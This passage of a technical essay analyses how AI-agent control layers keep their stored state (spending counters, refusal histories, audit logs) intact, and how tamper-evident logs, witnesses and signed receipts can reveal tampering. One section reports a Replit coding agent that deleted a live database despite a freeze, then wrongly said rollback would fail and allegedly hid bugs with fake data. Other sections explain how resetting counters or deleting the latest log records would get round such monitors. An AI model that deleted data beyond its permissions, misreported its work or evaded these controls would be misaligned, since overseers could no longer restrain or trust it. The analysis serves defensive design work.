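Someone with administrative rights can also change the rules without altering the records. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user message. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. Grok then brought up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

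xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it, as the company acknowledged in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised further checks on its employees. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so this was the second such explanation in about three months.

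A system prompt guides a model, whereas a control layer's policy decides whether an action runs, but in both cases a person with access to a configuration file can change what the system does without touching its program. Configuration is easier to repair than history, because the company can put the old text back. A counter can't be repaired this way, because its correct value depends on everything that has happened up to that moment. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders examine the changes it publishes but does not by itself prove that the running chatbot uses the published version.

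### Stolen credentials and software flaws

Someone who steals an administrator's password can change whatever the administrator can. The log records those changes under the administrator's name, which makes the theft harder to recognise than a break-in from an unknown account.

The Akhter case also shows how passwords stored in one database can give access to other systems. On 1 February 2025, more than two weeks before the dismissals, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib was able to get it with a database query because the database stored it in readable form, and someone then used it to open the complainant's e-mail. According to the indictment, Muneeb collected about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and logged in to victims' e-mail accounts hundreds of times. These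 were ordinary users' passwords, so the case doesn't show a thief taking over a control layer. A state backend that stores administrators' keys in readable form would expose them in the same way, with more serious consequences.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The design's control layer is an agent gateway, which handles authentication, approvals, budgets and logging, and gets each decision from a policy engine. The paper recommends credentials that expire quickly and work with only one service, which limits what someone can do with a stolen copy.

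Putting all these functions in the gateway makes it hard for an agent to avoid, but a flaw that gives an attacker control of the gateway exposes all of them at once. Podala Narasimha lists the gateway and the policy engine among the design's trusted components, and names flaws in the policy engine as a residual risk. The insider in the threat model is a user with few privileges who tries to get the agent to exceed them. The model therefore does not cover a gateway administrator, much as Fernandez's list of attackers omits database administrators.

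An attacker can also reach the stored state through other software on the same machine. Cloud companies often run programs in containers, isolated packages that share the host's operating system. Laws and colleagues cite three catalogued flaws, numbered in 2019, 2023 and 2024, as examples of how an attacker can gain higher privileges in such an environment. Someone who breaks out of one container may reach a decision program or state backend in another, even if neither has a bug. The three flaws show that this can happen on the kind of infrastructure control layers use, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used them to change an agent's history.

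A flaw that only leaks data can help an attacker use one of the other routes. Laws and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's assistant Copilot that became public in June 2025. A malicious e-mail could extract sensitive data from the text the assistant was working with, without the user clicking on anything. EchoLeak did not let the attacker write to a database, but if that text had contained a database password, the attacker could have used the password elsewhere. Podala Narasimha's design keeps passwords and keys on the servers that run the tools and never passes them to the model, so the model cannot leak them.

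### Agents that can reach the database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent's commands still went through, so the freeze was apparently an instruction to the agent and not a restriction on its account.

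Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the agent had been working in development, the environment for building and testing software, and had deleted data in production, the live system. He called this unacceptable. Replit began to separate the development and production databases automatically, which removes the agent's access to the live one, and Masad announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation is more relevant to a control layer, because if the layer had kept its counters in the live database under the same credentials, the agent could have deleted them too.

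When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. He also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV (2025). An agent's account is therefore poor evidence of what it has deleted or whether the data can be recovered. It is equally poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is text that a language model produced afterwards, and nobody can check it against a record of the model's motives.

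Podala Narasimha's design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The agent has no network route to the cluster's management interface and can act only through the gateway. The platform team controls the link between the agent's identity and its cloud permissions, because an agent that could edit its own settings could give itself wider permissions.

One of the sample rules stops agents from changing workloads in Kubernetes' own partitions of the cluster and in the partition that holds the agents, but it omits the separate partition where another sample places the gateway. Podala Narasimha offers the rules as illustrations, and an agent would still need permissions that the rest of the design withholds. However, an operator who copied the rule unchanged would depend entirely on those other barriers to protect the gateway's program. Adding the gateway's partition to the rule closes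 this gap.

### Restores, failovers and maintenance

The usual remedy for a deletion is to restore a backup, which also rolls the database back to an earlier state. The GSA recovered its databases as they were four days earlier. If a control layer lost four days of changes, someone would have to revoke again every credential the company had revoked in that time. Staff restoring a database under pressure have little reason to think of this, since the system appears to be working.

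Backups can also conflict with another safety measure. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents' long-term memory support rollback, so that an operator can undo an attack that has planted false instructions there. If the same database holds the memory and the counters, rolling back the whole database erases the agent's recent refusals along with the planted instructions. Operators can avoid this by using separate databases or backups that staff can restore one table at a time.

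A failover loses less, but it happens without anyone deciding on it. Many databases keep a standby copy that takes over if the main one fails. To save time, the main database often confirms a change before the standby has received it. If the standby is *L* seconds behind and the control layer makes *r* decisions a second, a failure can erase up to

*L* × *r*

decisions. At a delay of two seconds and five decisions a second, that is ten. Even one can matter. In the payment example, suppose the main database raises the day's total from €3,000 to €7,000 and fails before the standby receives the change. The standby still shows €3,000, so the agent can spend another €7,000 and reach €14,000 on a budget of €10,000.

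An operator can prevent this kind of loss by making the database wait until a majority of its copies have stored each change. SAGA's proposed setup does this with Raft, a method for keeping copies of a database in agreement. Laws and colleagues explain that 2*f* + 1 copies keep the data intact if *f* of them fail, so three copies tolerate one failure and five tolerate two. Waiting for a majority slows the response to each change. Raft protects against copies that stop working, but not against copies that return false data.

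Routine maintenance can alter the stored state even when nothing fails. Operators delete old rows on a schedule to save space, and the person who writes the schedule may not know which rows the control layer still uses. The Agent Control Protocol, for example, counts refusals for 24 hours, so a clean-up job that deletes them after 12 would halve that period. Some databases can also discard entries automatically when they run short of memory. The control layer then loses part of its history at the busiest times, with no administrator's command for an auditor to find.

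## The view that storage integrity is the deployer's responsibility

Most ways to reach the stored state go through accounts, machines and backups that belong to the deployer, the organisation that installs and runs the control layer. The layer's designers have no control over these. Many therefore state that they assume the storage is intact, and leave the deployer to ensure that it is. Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol takes this approach, as do many other control layers published in 2026.

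### The case for assuming intact storage

Every monitor has to trust some components. If a designer adds a second program to check the payment counters for tampering, that program needs its own record of the correct values, and whoever administers the machine holding that record has to be trusted. If the counters are signed, whoever holds the key has to be trusted. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for passing signed security information between an agent's controls, puts the revocation records and the list of used single-use numbers inside the trusted computing base, along with the keys. An attacker who steals the key of one stage can impersonate only that stage and still has to pass the other checks. But if the attacker steals a key that the system accepts as a root authority, all the guarantees that rest on that key fail. A designer has to stop adding checks at some point, and should state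 which components are trusted without further checks.

A clear stopping point also makes it possible to prove guarantees. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back an agent's actions until it approves them. The design assumes that the monitor, the layer that isolates the agent, and the host machine can be trusted, but that the agent may be completely hostile. Under those assumptions, every effect passes through the monitor, nothing becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no refused effect is visible outside. The guarantees would be false without the assumption about the host, because whoever controls the host can release an action directly.

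Experiments need a boundary for the same reason. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a protocol that ties each user approval to at most one action by an outside service, such as sending one e-mail. In tests where an attacker fully controlled the program that proposes actions, the protocol blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. The prototype keeps its approvals and quotas in SQLite, a database stored in a single file, on a host that a trusted maintainer controls. If the attacker could also have edited that file, the result would have depended on the file's permissions as much as on the protocol.

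The designer also doesn't know how much is at stake in each deployment. A company whose agent books meeting rooms can reasonably keep its counters in an ordinary database, while a bank may want separate administrators and specialised hardware. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a design that adjusts an agent's authority as the evidence for its reliability changes. The design works with both strong and weak connections to outside systems, but the deployer has to state what each connection guarantees and limit the agent accordingly. The same approach would work for storage, with the deployer giving a smaller allowance to an agent whose counters are easy to alter.

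### Whom the assumptions exclude

Designers who assume intact storage differ on who they assume cannot tamper with it. Shajari mainly rules out tampering by the agent. His design gives each version of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. If a trading agent places an order under epoch 41 and its limits shrink while the order is waiting, the epoch becomes 42 and the layer rejects the order. Shajari assumes that the agent cannot alter the policy, its own limits, the epochs or the layer's decisions. He writes that if an agent did alter them, this would violate an assumption of the architecture and would not count as a failure of the mechanism. His tests do not cover stolen credentials or a bypassed checkpoint.

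Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, make a much broader assumption. They consider agents that change their own code and make copies of themselves. If an agent with a budget of 100 units makes two copies and each inherits the full budget, the pair can spend 200. A shared ledger prevents this by dividing the budget between them. The attacker in their model controls every agent, including its code and its language model, and can crash the software that coordinates the copies, but they assume the attacker cannot rewrite a committed ledger record. This is one of ten numbered assumptions, and Zhu and Wang say their proofs hold only if all ten do.

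*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also numbers its assumptions and warns that violating any of them voids the corresponding guarantees. The system sits between agents and the operating system, and agents reach models, tools and storage only through its interfaces. It relies on small checking programs inside the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. The paper assumes that an attacker cannot change those programs without kernel-level rights, and it places compromise of the host kernel out of scope. It considers an honest operator who sets overly generous rules, but not a malicious one who attacks the host.

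In *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), an agent decides when industrial machines need maintenance. The attacker can plant text in the manuals the agent reads and distort the sensor data, but cannot change the model that predicts a machine's remaining life, the data used to calibrate that model, the physical limits, the reference policy or the monitor's code. Arunkumar and colleagues write that a monitor must be out of the attacker's reach "or it protects nothing", so they keep the checks and their settings outside the agent's container.

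Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a gate that blocks prohibited actions before they take effect. The proposal is conceptual, with no implementation or measurements. Ahn says the architecture gives no unconditional guarantee if someone compromises the gate or the root key that signs its policies. Ahn also wants designers to state whether the attacker can compromise the kernel, an external service or a privileged operator. None of the other four designs names the privileged operator as a possible attacker in this way.

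| Design | Agent | Administrator | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shajari | Cannot alter policy, limits, epochs or decisions | Not addressed for these records | Left to the deployer |
| Zhu and Wang | Cannot rewrite the ledger | Excluded without being named | Excluded without being named |
| Zou and colleagues | Cannot bypass the interfaces | Mistakes considered, attacks on the host excluded | Kernel compromise out of scope |
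| Arunkumar and colleagues | Cannot alter the monitor or its settings | Excluded without being named | Excluded without being named |
| Ahn | Cannot control the gate | The designer must say | The designer must say |

Similar assumptions appear in many other designs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists the append-only store for audit evidence among its trusted parts and assumes the attacker cannot compromise it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) includes the audit system and the management of stored state in its trusted computing base. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) assumes that the ledger is append-only and that news of revocations arrives in time. *AgenticOS* (2026) takes policies and human approvals from a "trusted management plane", which in practice means trusting whoever runs it. SAGA likewise trusts its central Provider.

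The breadth of the assumption affects how much the deployer has to control. The deployer can keep an agent from writing to a database just by withholding a password, but to make sure that nobody rewrites a record, it has to control its own staff, machines and backups.

### Deployers who cannot meet the assumption or do not know about it

A small company may have only one person to administer the control layer, the database and the backups, so it cannot separate these jobs even if the designer clearly asks it to. Larger companies can break the assumption by accident, for example when a standby database takes over with old data.

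*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports three cases in production systems where a user or program had broader permissions than intended. No attacker was involved, and the causes were ordinary engineering decisions, such as letting a system continue with reduced functions after a failure or report success too early. In all three cases, those affected could not see the discrepancy. None of the cases involved tampering with storage, but a deployer who misses such errors could also miss that a counter had been reset.

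Some deployers never learn what they are supposed to protect. *ConfGuard* compares each prediction of a machine's remaining life with earlier predictions for the same machine, because remaining life should fall by one cycle with each cycle of use. Arunkumar and colleagues do not include these earlier predictions in their list of things the attacker cannot modify. If there are none, their algorithm skips the comparison and checks only whether the prediction is too close to zero.

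This example applies the published rules. Suppose a machine has 24 cycles left and an attacker distorts the sensor data so that the model predicts 89. The policy recommends no action if the lower end of the predicted range is above 60 cycles. The range extends about 28 cycles on each side of the prediction, so its lower end is 61. With an intact history, the monitor detects a rise of 65 cycles where none is expected. This exceeds the allowed deviation, which was about 18 cycles in one of the tested settings, so the monitor alerts a person. With an empty history, the monitor accepts the prediction and the machine goes without maintenance.

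Arunkumar and colleagues compared the monitor with a version that uses only fixed limits, which is close to what remains when the history is empty. They did not test deletion itself. An attacker who stayed below the alarm threshold could cause needless maintenance in 52.9% of readings from healthy machines under fixed limits, and in 4.6% with the history. For machines close to failure, the attacker could suppress maintenance in 15.1% of readings under fixed limits and in none with the history. So most of the protection against a hidden attack comes from the history, which is missing from the list.

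An attacker can also corrupt this history without access to the database. Each accepted prediction becomes part of the history, so a patient attacker can shift the history gradually. In the tests, an idealised attacker of this kind caused false alarms in 63.8% of readings from healthy machines. Arunkumar and colleagues report this limit, which would remain even if a deployer protected the database perfectly.

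Defenders of the assumption can reply that a deployer should make someone responsible for meeting it, and should give the agent less authority if nobody can. Tong and colleagues give the responsibility to a named maintainer, who keeps an inventory of all the credentials, processes and network routes that could produce a protected action, and updates its version number when any of them changes. The software checks that the deployment matches the inventory, but it cannot discover a route that the maintainer left out. This answers the objection for listed items, but it does not help a *ConfGuard* deployer who protects everything on the published list and leaves the history exposed.

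### Administrators who remain inside the boundary

Withholding the database password from the agent does not stop an administrator, who needs it to do the job, from changing the stored state. In Shajari's trading example, an administrator could set the current epoch from 42 back to 41. The waiting order would then match again and could go through, although the agent had altered nothing. Shajari recognises a related problem: sources of evidence about an agent are not independent of it if they share its infrastructure or administrators, even when the design separates them.

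Zhu and Wang's ledger shows how much can depend on old records. They calculate an agent's remaining budget as

remaining budget = original grant − sum of the amounts on its receipts.

If an agent has spent 90 of its 100 units, it has 10 left. If an administrator deletes the receipts for that spending, the formula gives 100 again. A further check, which adds past spending to the remaining budget and compares the total with the original grant, also passes because the deletion has reduced recorded spending to zero. Zhu and Wang require that missing information never leads to approval, but the ledger has no sign that a receipt is missing. This is not an error in their proof, because their assumption rules out the deletion.

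The gap is harder to defend in a design that explicitly distrusts administrators. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a program that holds the credentials for changing a company's cloud systems and uses them only for changes with a valid certificate. They do not assume that local operators or administrators are honest, since one could attempt a malicious emergency override. But they do assume that the ledger is append-only. To stop someone from using a certificate twice, the broker checks that

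(cid, nonce) ∉ L_used,

where *cid* identifies the approved change, *nonce* is the certificate's single-use number, and L_used is the set of pairs already in the ledger. If an administrator deletes the pair, the condition becomes true again.

The broker also checks that the certificate is unexpired and unrevoked, and that the target system has not changed too much since the approval. These checks would stop many repeated changes but might allow a second restart of the same service, because a restart leaves the system much as it was. He and Yu's two assumptions are compatible if the distrusted administrators have no rights over the ledger, but He and Yu do not say who should run it instead.

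One reply is that a control layer exists to restrain agents, and that companies already have other ways to restrain staff. This works only for administrators who already have at least as much power over the protected systems as tampering would give them. An administrator who can send money directly has no need to reset an agent's counters, so the threat model can reasonably leave that person out. But a database administrator often has no right to make payments, and the control layer gives that person a power that the job did not include. By resetting a counter, the database administrator can let the agent pay more than the company allows, and the bank's records will show the agent's account.

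### Assumptions advertised as properties

Zou and colleagues argue in their abstract that operators can give agents more powerful tools because the boundary is "architecturally non-bypassable", and in their introduction they call it non-bypassable "by construction". But in the section on remaining risks, they write that the whole security argument assumes that agents have no other route to models, tools and storage. An agent that kept an old password or direct access to files could get around the system, and they call preventing this "a deployment responsibility".

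A reader who stops at the introduction could therefore give an agent broader access because of a property that the reader's own company has to supply. Similarly, the Agent Control Protocol assumes tamper-resistant storage and then lists that assumption, under the name history integrity, among the properties it enforces.

Zou and colleagues do state the condition clearly, and a property that holds under a condition is still a property. An abstract has to leave things out, but lack of space is a weak excuse for omitting a condition on which everything else depends, because the condition often fits into the same sentence as the claim. He and Yu write in their abstract that certified authority becomes enforceable at the moment of change "provided that production mutation APIs reject non-broker identities", meaning that the company's systems must refuse changes from anyone except the broker. Zhu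 and Wang's abstract lists complete mediation and durable state among the conditions for their proofs.

### When the assumption is legitimate

It is reasonable to assume intact storage if the assumption is specific, someone can meet it, and its failure can be noticed.

A specific assumption names the component, who must be unable to change it, and which guarantee fails if they can. *SecureClaw* (2026) does much of this in a table of its trusted components. If an attacker compromises the store that holds sensitive text for the agent, the text is no longer confidential. If the attacker compromises the program that carries out actions, the control over actions fails completely. A deployer can use such a table to decide what to protect first. Tong and colleagues similarly specify that a stolen confirmation key defeats the assurance that the user was present but does not let the thief forge the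 user's original authorisation.

If the assumption only rules out writes by the agent, any competent deployer can meet it by giving the agent an account that cannot write to the state backend. But no deployer can guarantee that nobody will rewrite a record in an ordinary database, because its administrator has the rights to do so. An assumption that broad requires either additional technology or an explicit decision to trust the administrator.

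The hardest part of protecting stored state is noticing when that protection has failed. Tong and colleagues' protocol refuses to proceed if it loses its stored state, so a missing database causes an obvious stoppage, but an edited quota does not. In their experiments, a separate recorder that did not read the protocol's database counted the actions that reached the outside service. A deployer could count actions the same way in normal operation. Two e-mails for one approval would then reveal a problem even if someone had altered the approval records.

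Detection sometimes depends on an optional feature that the deployer must turn on. In *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising an agent's actions and recording evidence of them, the promise to reveal deleted audit records applies only when a feature called anchoring is on. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a compromise of the decision component is detectable only if the protection of the audit records is rooted outside that component. *SecureClaw* recommends independent monitoring of all its trusted components for high-assurance deployments.

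By these standards, Shajari's assumption is legitimate with respect to the agent. It lists what the agent must not change, a deployer can enforce it with ordinary permissions, and the database can log any attempt to get around them. But it gives little protection against an administrator, who may be able to change the epoch and then delete the log entry of the change.

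## The view that tampering must leave evidence

An administrator who can change a counter can often also delete the log entry recording the change. Designers of tamper-evident logs accept that this may happen, and they link the records so that a later reader can detect it. How useful the links are depends on which alterations they reveal and whether anyone checks them before the agent's next action.

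### A chain of five records

Suppose the payment agent's log holds five records from one morning:

1. Payment of €3,000 allowed.
2. Payment of €4,000 allowed.
3. Payment to a barred account refused.
4. Payment to a barred account refused.
5. Payment to a barred account refused, and a cooldown starts.

The logging program hashes each record together with the hash of the record before it. Fernandez gives the formula for his audit ledger as

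h_n = SHA-256(e_n ‖ h_(n−1)),

where e_n is the *n*th record, SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The program stores each hash next to its record. The latest hash, here h_5, is the log head. It depends on every record so far, so anyone who holds a copy of it can later check all five.

If an administrator changes record 2 to €400, a reader who recalculates h_2 gets a value that doesn't match the stored one. Replacing the stored h_2 moves the mismatch to record 3, because the program computed h_3 from the old h_2. Deleting record 3 causes a mismatch at record 4 for the same reason.

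Removing records from the end causes no mismatch. Removing record 5 erases the cooldown and leaves a valid chain of four records with head h_4. If records 3 to 5 are removed, the agent appears never to have been refused. Recent refusals restrict an agent the most, so an attacker has the most reason to remove the end of the log.

The chain also does not protect against someone who recalculates it. SHA-256 uses no secret, so an administrator who edits record 2 can recompute and store h_2 to h_5. Designers therefore usually have the logging program sign each record, so that rebuilding the chain requires the signing key. A database administrator may not have that key, but whoever runs the logging program's machine can usually read it or have the program sign any record they choose.

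*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control layer that keeps its signing keys in a key-management service, which signs on request and never releases the keys. This prevents theft of the keys but not misuse of the service. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who had kept an earlier export of the log would have evidence of the change.

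### A test with 2,000 deletions

Krti Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports a test of how often a chain fails to reveal a deletion. Each of 2,000 trials removed one record from a random position in a sealed log. Checking the chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions and missed about 236, all of them deletions of the last record. Checking a separately attested log head as well revealed all 2,000.

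The miss rate depends on the length of the log. A random deletion from a log of *n* records removes the last one with probability 1/*n*, so a miss rate of 0.118 implies an *n* of about 8.5. A log of eight records would produce 250 misses on average and a log of nine 222, so 236 is within normal variation for either. With 1,000 records, the same test would detect 99.9% of deletions from the bare chain.

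These percentages don't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose records at random. A bare chain never detects the removal of only the latest records, however long the chain is.

The perfect result with the attested head also depends on timing, because the head has to cover the last record. If the log grows by *r* records a second and the system issues a new head every *T* seconds, up to *r* × *T* of the latest records are unprotected. At five records a second and one head a minute, that is up to 300 records. Tallam names two residual risks, which are that an attacker may obtain the signing key or may suppress the periodic attestation. A missing head must therefore trigger an alarm, or an attacker can block new heads unnoticed.

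### Log heads kept elsewhere

A log head protects the log only if anyone who can alter the log can't also replace every copy of the head. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a program that holds an agent's credentials and signs each of its calls to outside services. Every signed call includes the current log head, so each service the agent contacts receives a copy. If an administrator later removes or rewrites records that a head covers, the log no longer matches the copies the services received, even if the administrator has the signing key.

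The program also sends a signed heartbeat, a regular message that shows it is still running. An administrator of its host can stop the program, but this leaves a gap in the heartbeats that others can prove. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, do not pass through the program. The agent's own software reports those actions, and the log labels them as self-reported because a compromised agent could leave them out or invent them.

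Somebody still has to compare the log with a saved head. A reader who receives only part of the log can easily be misled, because every record in an extract can pass its own check while others are missing. Oswal and Cadeddu label each export with the period it covers and whether it is complete. They write that the completeness field must default to "false" when the software cannot determine the answer. They got this wrong in their own system at first and later fixed it.

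### Keys that cannot sign the past

A stolen signing key normally lets the thief forge old records as easily as new ones. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to prevent this, which Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed further in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging program replaces its secret key at regular intervals with a hash of the key,

K_(i+1) = H(K_i),

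and erases the old one. It uses the current key to compute a check value for each new record. A hash is infeasible to reverse, so an intruder who steals K_5 cannot recover K_4 and cannot forge check values for records from the fourth interval or earlier. A separate, trusted machine keeps the first key, from which it can recalculate all the others and check the whole log.

Keys of this kind are called forward-secure. They limit what an intruder, such as someone with a stolen password, can do to records from before the break-in, but the intruder can still forge later records or delete the most recent ones. They are much weaker against a dishonest administrator who had access from the beginning, because that person could have copied K_1 before the program erased it or could find it in an old backup of the machine.

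After a signing key is stolen, the log's readers also need a rule for which old signatures to trust. Fernandez's protocol treats everything signed with a revoked key as invalid once a verifier learns of the revocation. Read literally, this includes genuine ledger records from before the theft. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a rule that keeps them valid. In its protocol, Sello, a public log run by someone else records when each record arrives, and only records that arrived before the key was revoked stay valid. A thief can put a false date inside a record but can't change its arrival time. Forgeries that arrive between the theft and the revocation will still be accepted.

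### Merkle trees

To check one record of a hash chain against a saved head, a reader needs all the records after it. A Merkle tree shortens the check. The program hashes the five records separately, which gives l_1 to l_5, and then combines the results in pairs:

a = H(l_1 ‖ l_2)
b = H(l_3 ‖ l_4)
c = H(a ‖ b)
root = H(c ‖ l_5)

The signed root is the log head. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof consisting of the hashes l_1, b and l_5. The reader hashes record 2, combines that hash with l_1 to get a, then with b to get c, then with l_5, and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds about one hash to the proof.

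A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose a reader saved the root, c, when the log had four records. When the log has five records, the operator supplies l_5, and the reader checks that H(c ‖ l_5) equals the new root. If the operator had changed record 2 in the meantime, the two would not match. The check works the same way for other pairs of log sizes, though most need a few more hashes.

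Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach worked out such structures for logs in 2009. According to Jing Zhang's *Right to History* (2026), they showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof on billions of certificates. The proofs reveal the same alterations as a saved chain head, but they are short and do not contain the other records, so a company can let many outsiders check its log without showing them its payments.

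An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the reader has received every relevant record. Figuera gives the example of a log operator who returns ten matching receipts out of twenty. All ten pass every check. In the payment example, valid proofs for records 3 and 4 do not rule out a further refusal, and the cooldown depends on the third. Figuera describes three ways to establish completeness:

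- The log can sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a given log size.
- The reader can download the whole log and search it.
- The service that writes the receipts can send them to several independent logs, and the reader can query all of them.

The first version of Sello includes none of these. Its reference log, a public service called Rekor, may need additional software to support searches for an agent's receipts.

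Deleting old records to save space also becomes more complicated. Tallam notes that the operator must either keep the roots and proofs for the deleted records or accept that nobody can check whether the records from before a certain date are complete.

### Different logs for different readers

An operator with the signing key can keep two versions of the log. The decision program reads a version that ends at record 2 and contains no refusals, while an auditor receives all five records. If new records are then added to each version separately, both have valid hashes and a correctly signed head, and neither reader can discover the other version from its own copy alone.

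Parties who have been shown different histories of the same log can discover this by comparing heads, because no consistency proof connects them. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations with language models, compares heads between a user's devices. Users can go back and continue a conversation differently, so the design has to allow for two incompatible histories that may both be genuine. A control layer's log should have no such branches.

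Witnesses make the comparison systematic. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last head it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers then reject any head without enough witness signatures. If they require signatures from *t* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting heads can both qualify only if at least

2*t* − *n*

witnesses signed both. With five witnesses and a requirement of four, at least three would have to break the rules. A requirement of two gives no such protection, since the operator could show one version to two witnesses and the other version to two others.

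Witnesses would also catch an honest mistake. If staff restore the log from a backup taken after record 2 and the agent keeps running, the new records conflict with the head the witnesses have stored. The witnesses will not sign, and the company learns that three refusals are missing. Without witnesses, the restore would have lifted the cooldown without anyone noticing.

The table shows what each protection reveals. "Hidden" means that a reader who checks the log finds nothing wrong.

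| Protection | Edit without the signing key | Removal of the latest records | Rebuild with the signing key | Two versions of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Hidden if the attacker recalculates the hashes | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Chain with signed records | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Forward-secure keys added | Visible | Hidden | Visible for records from before the theft | Hidden |
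| Head kept elsewhere | Visible | Visible for records the head covers | Visible for records the head covers | Hidden unless readers compare heads |
| Merkle tree with saved roots | Visible | Visible for records the root covers | Visible for records the root covers | Hidden unless readers compare roots |
| Witnesses | Visible | Visible for records they signed for | Visible for records they signed for | Visible if enough witnesses are honest |

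None of these protections shows that a record was true when the program wrote it, and if a payment was never logged, there is no record to check.

### A record before every action

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, address missing records by requiring a record of each action before it takes effect. In their design, a gateway decides whether to allow the action, and a recorder signs each event and links it to the previous one. A separate program, the effector, has the only credentials that can change outside systems and must obtain the recorder's signed acknowledgement before it acts. If no other program can use those credentials, every action within the system's boundary has a record that predates it.

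A validator then checks the finished record of a task. Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials of each of several attacks, including replaced contents, reordered events, deleted events and writes that bypassed the gateway. The validator rejected every altered record and accepted every unaltered one. They say this confirms that the mechanism works but does not measure its security, since the attackers in these trials could not forge signatures. They explain that the replaced, reordered and deleted events broke the hash links, while the writes that bypassed the gateway lacked a valid gateway decision. But deleting the last event breaks no link, so to detect that, the validator relies on the recorder's seal over the whole record.

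The protection added about 2.7 milliseconds to each task in a prototype on one machine. A single tool call took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.1, but a batch of 50 parallel calls took only 4.4% longer. A typical record of eight events compresses to 1.1 KB. Replaying a task also requires stored copies of the documents and tool responses the agent read, which can take 10 to 100 times as much space.

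Rhodes and Kang prove an upper limit on the chance that a task passes validation although it broke a rule. The limit is a sum. Some of its terms cover forged signatures and hash collisions, which are negligible with sound cryptography. Three others depend on how well the company runs the system:

ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The terms in the sum are the probabilities that an action takes effect without a record, that an action depends on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. No term covers theft or misuse of the recorder's key. The proof assumes that this key is safe, and Rhodes and Kang place its total compromise out of scope. The limit therefore does not cover a privileged operator who can sign as the recorder.

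The design's handling of revocation depends heavily on that assumption. An agent's contract sets out what the agent may do. The validator accepts the contract if the revocation log contains no earlier entry withdrawing it, so removing that entry makes the contract count as valid again. The design calls for a tamper-evident record store, but as the table shows, the validator can't detect the removal of the latest entries unless it has a head from another source.

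### Standards for agents' records

A transparency service is a log that accepts signed statements from many parties and returns signed receipts proving that the statements are in the log. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a working group on these services called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The group's original subject was where software and other products come from. *Agent Authenticator*, from November 2026, registers its log heads with a SCITT service at regular intervals, so SCITT services can already hold evidence about agents.

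A common format for the agents' records is less advanced. When Figuera surveyed the field in May 2026, none of the working group's drafts covered the tool calls of AI agents. He found two relevant proposals by individuals, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which it does not endorse. Tom Farley's draft defines signed receipts for access decisions but does not connect them to a transparency log. Joseph Michalak's draft specifies sending its receipts to SCITT-compatible logs. In both, the signer is a program that the agent's operator may control, so the operator could sign a false record and register it in a transparency log, which would preserve it unchanged.

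In Figuera's Sello, the service that the agent calls signs the receipt instead. If an agent calls a bank, the bank signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The agent's operator never holds the bank's key, so it cannot forge the receipt. Creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds of computing time on a laptop and checking one took 0.28, not including the time to send it to a real log. Each receipt is 467 bytes.

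Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that only Sello has the called service sign the receipts. But he also writes that Signet, one of the seven, lets the called server sign its responses with its own key, so his table may understate what Signet does, though Signet lacks the public log. A larger obstacle is that services have no reason of their own to issue receipts, and Figuera says current adoption is zero.

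### A business partner as witness

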